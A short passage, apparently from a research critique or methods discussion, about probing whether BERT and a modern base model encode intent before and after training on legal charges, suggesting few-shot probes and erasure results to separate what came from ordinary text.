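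The second row could be hard to interpret. Base BERT already did better than its charge-trained version, and a modern base model may separate nearly all the pairs before it has seen any charges, which would leave little room for improvement. The researchers should also train the probes on only a few dozen pairs, where a difference might still show. If there is still no difference, the model learned about intent from ordinary text, and the erasure results would show whether charge training taught it to use that knowledge.
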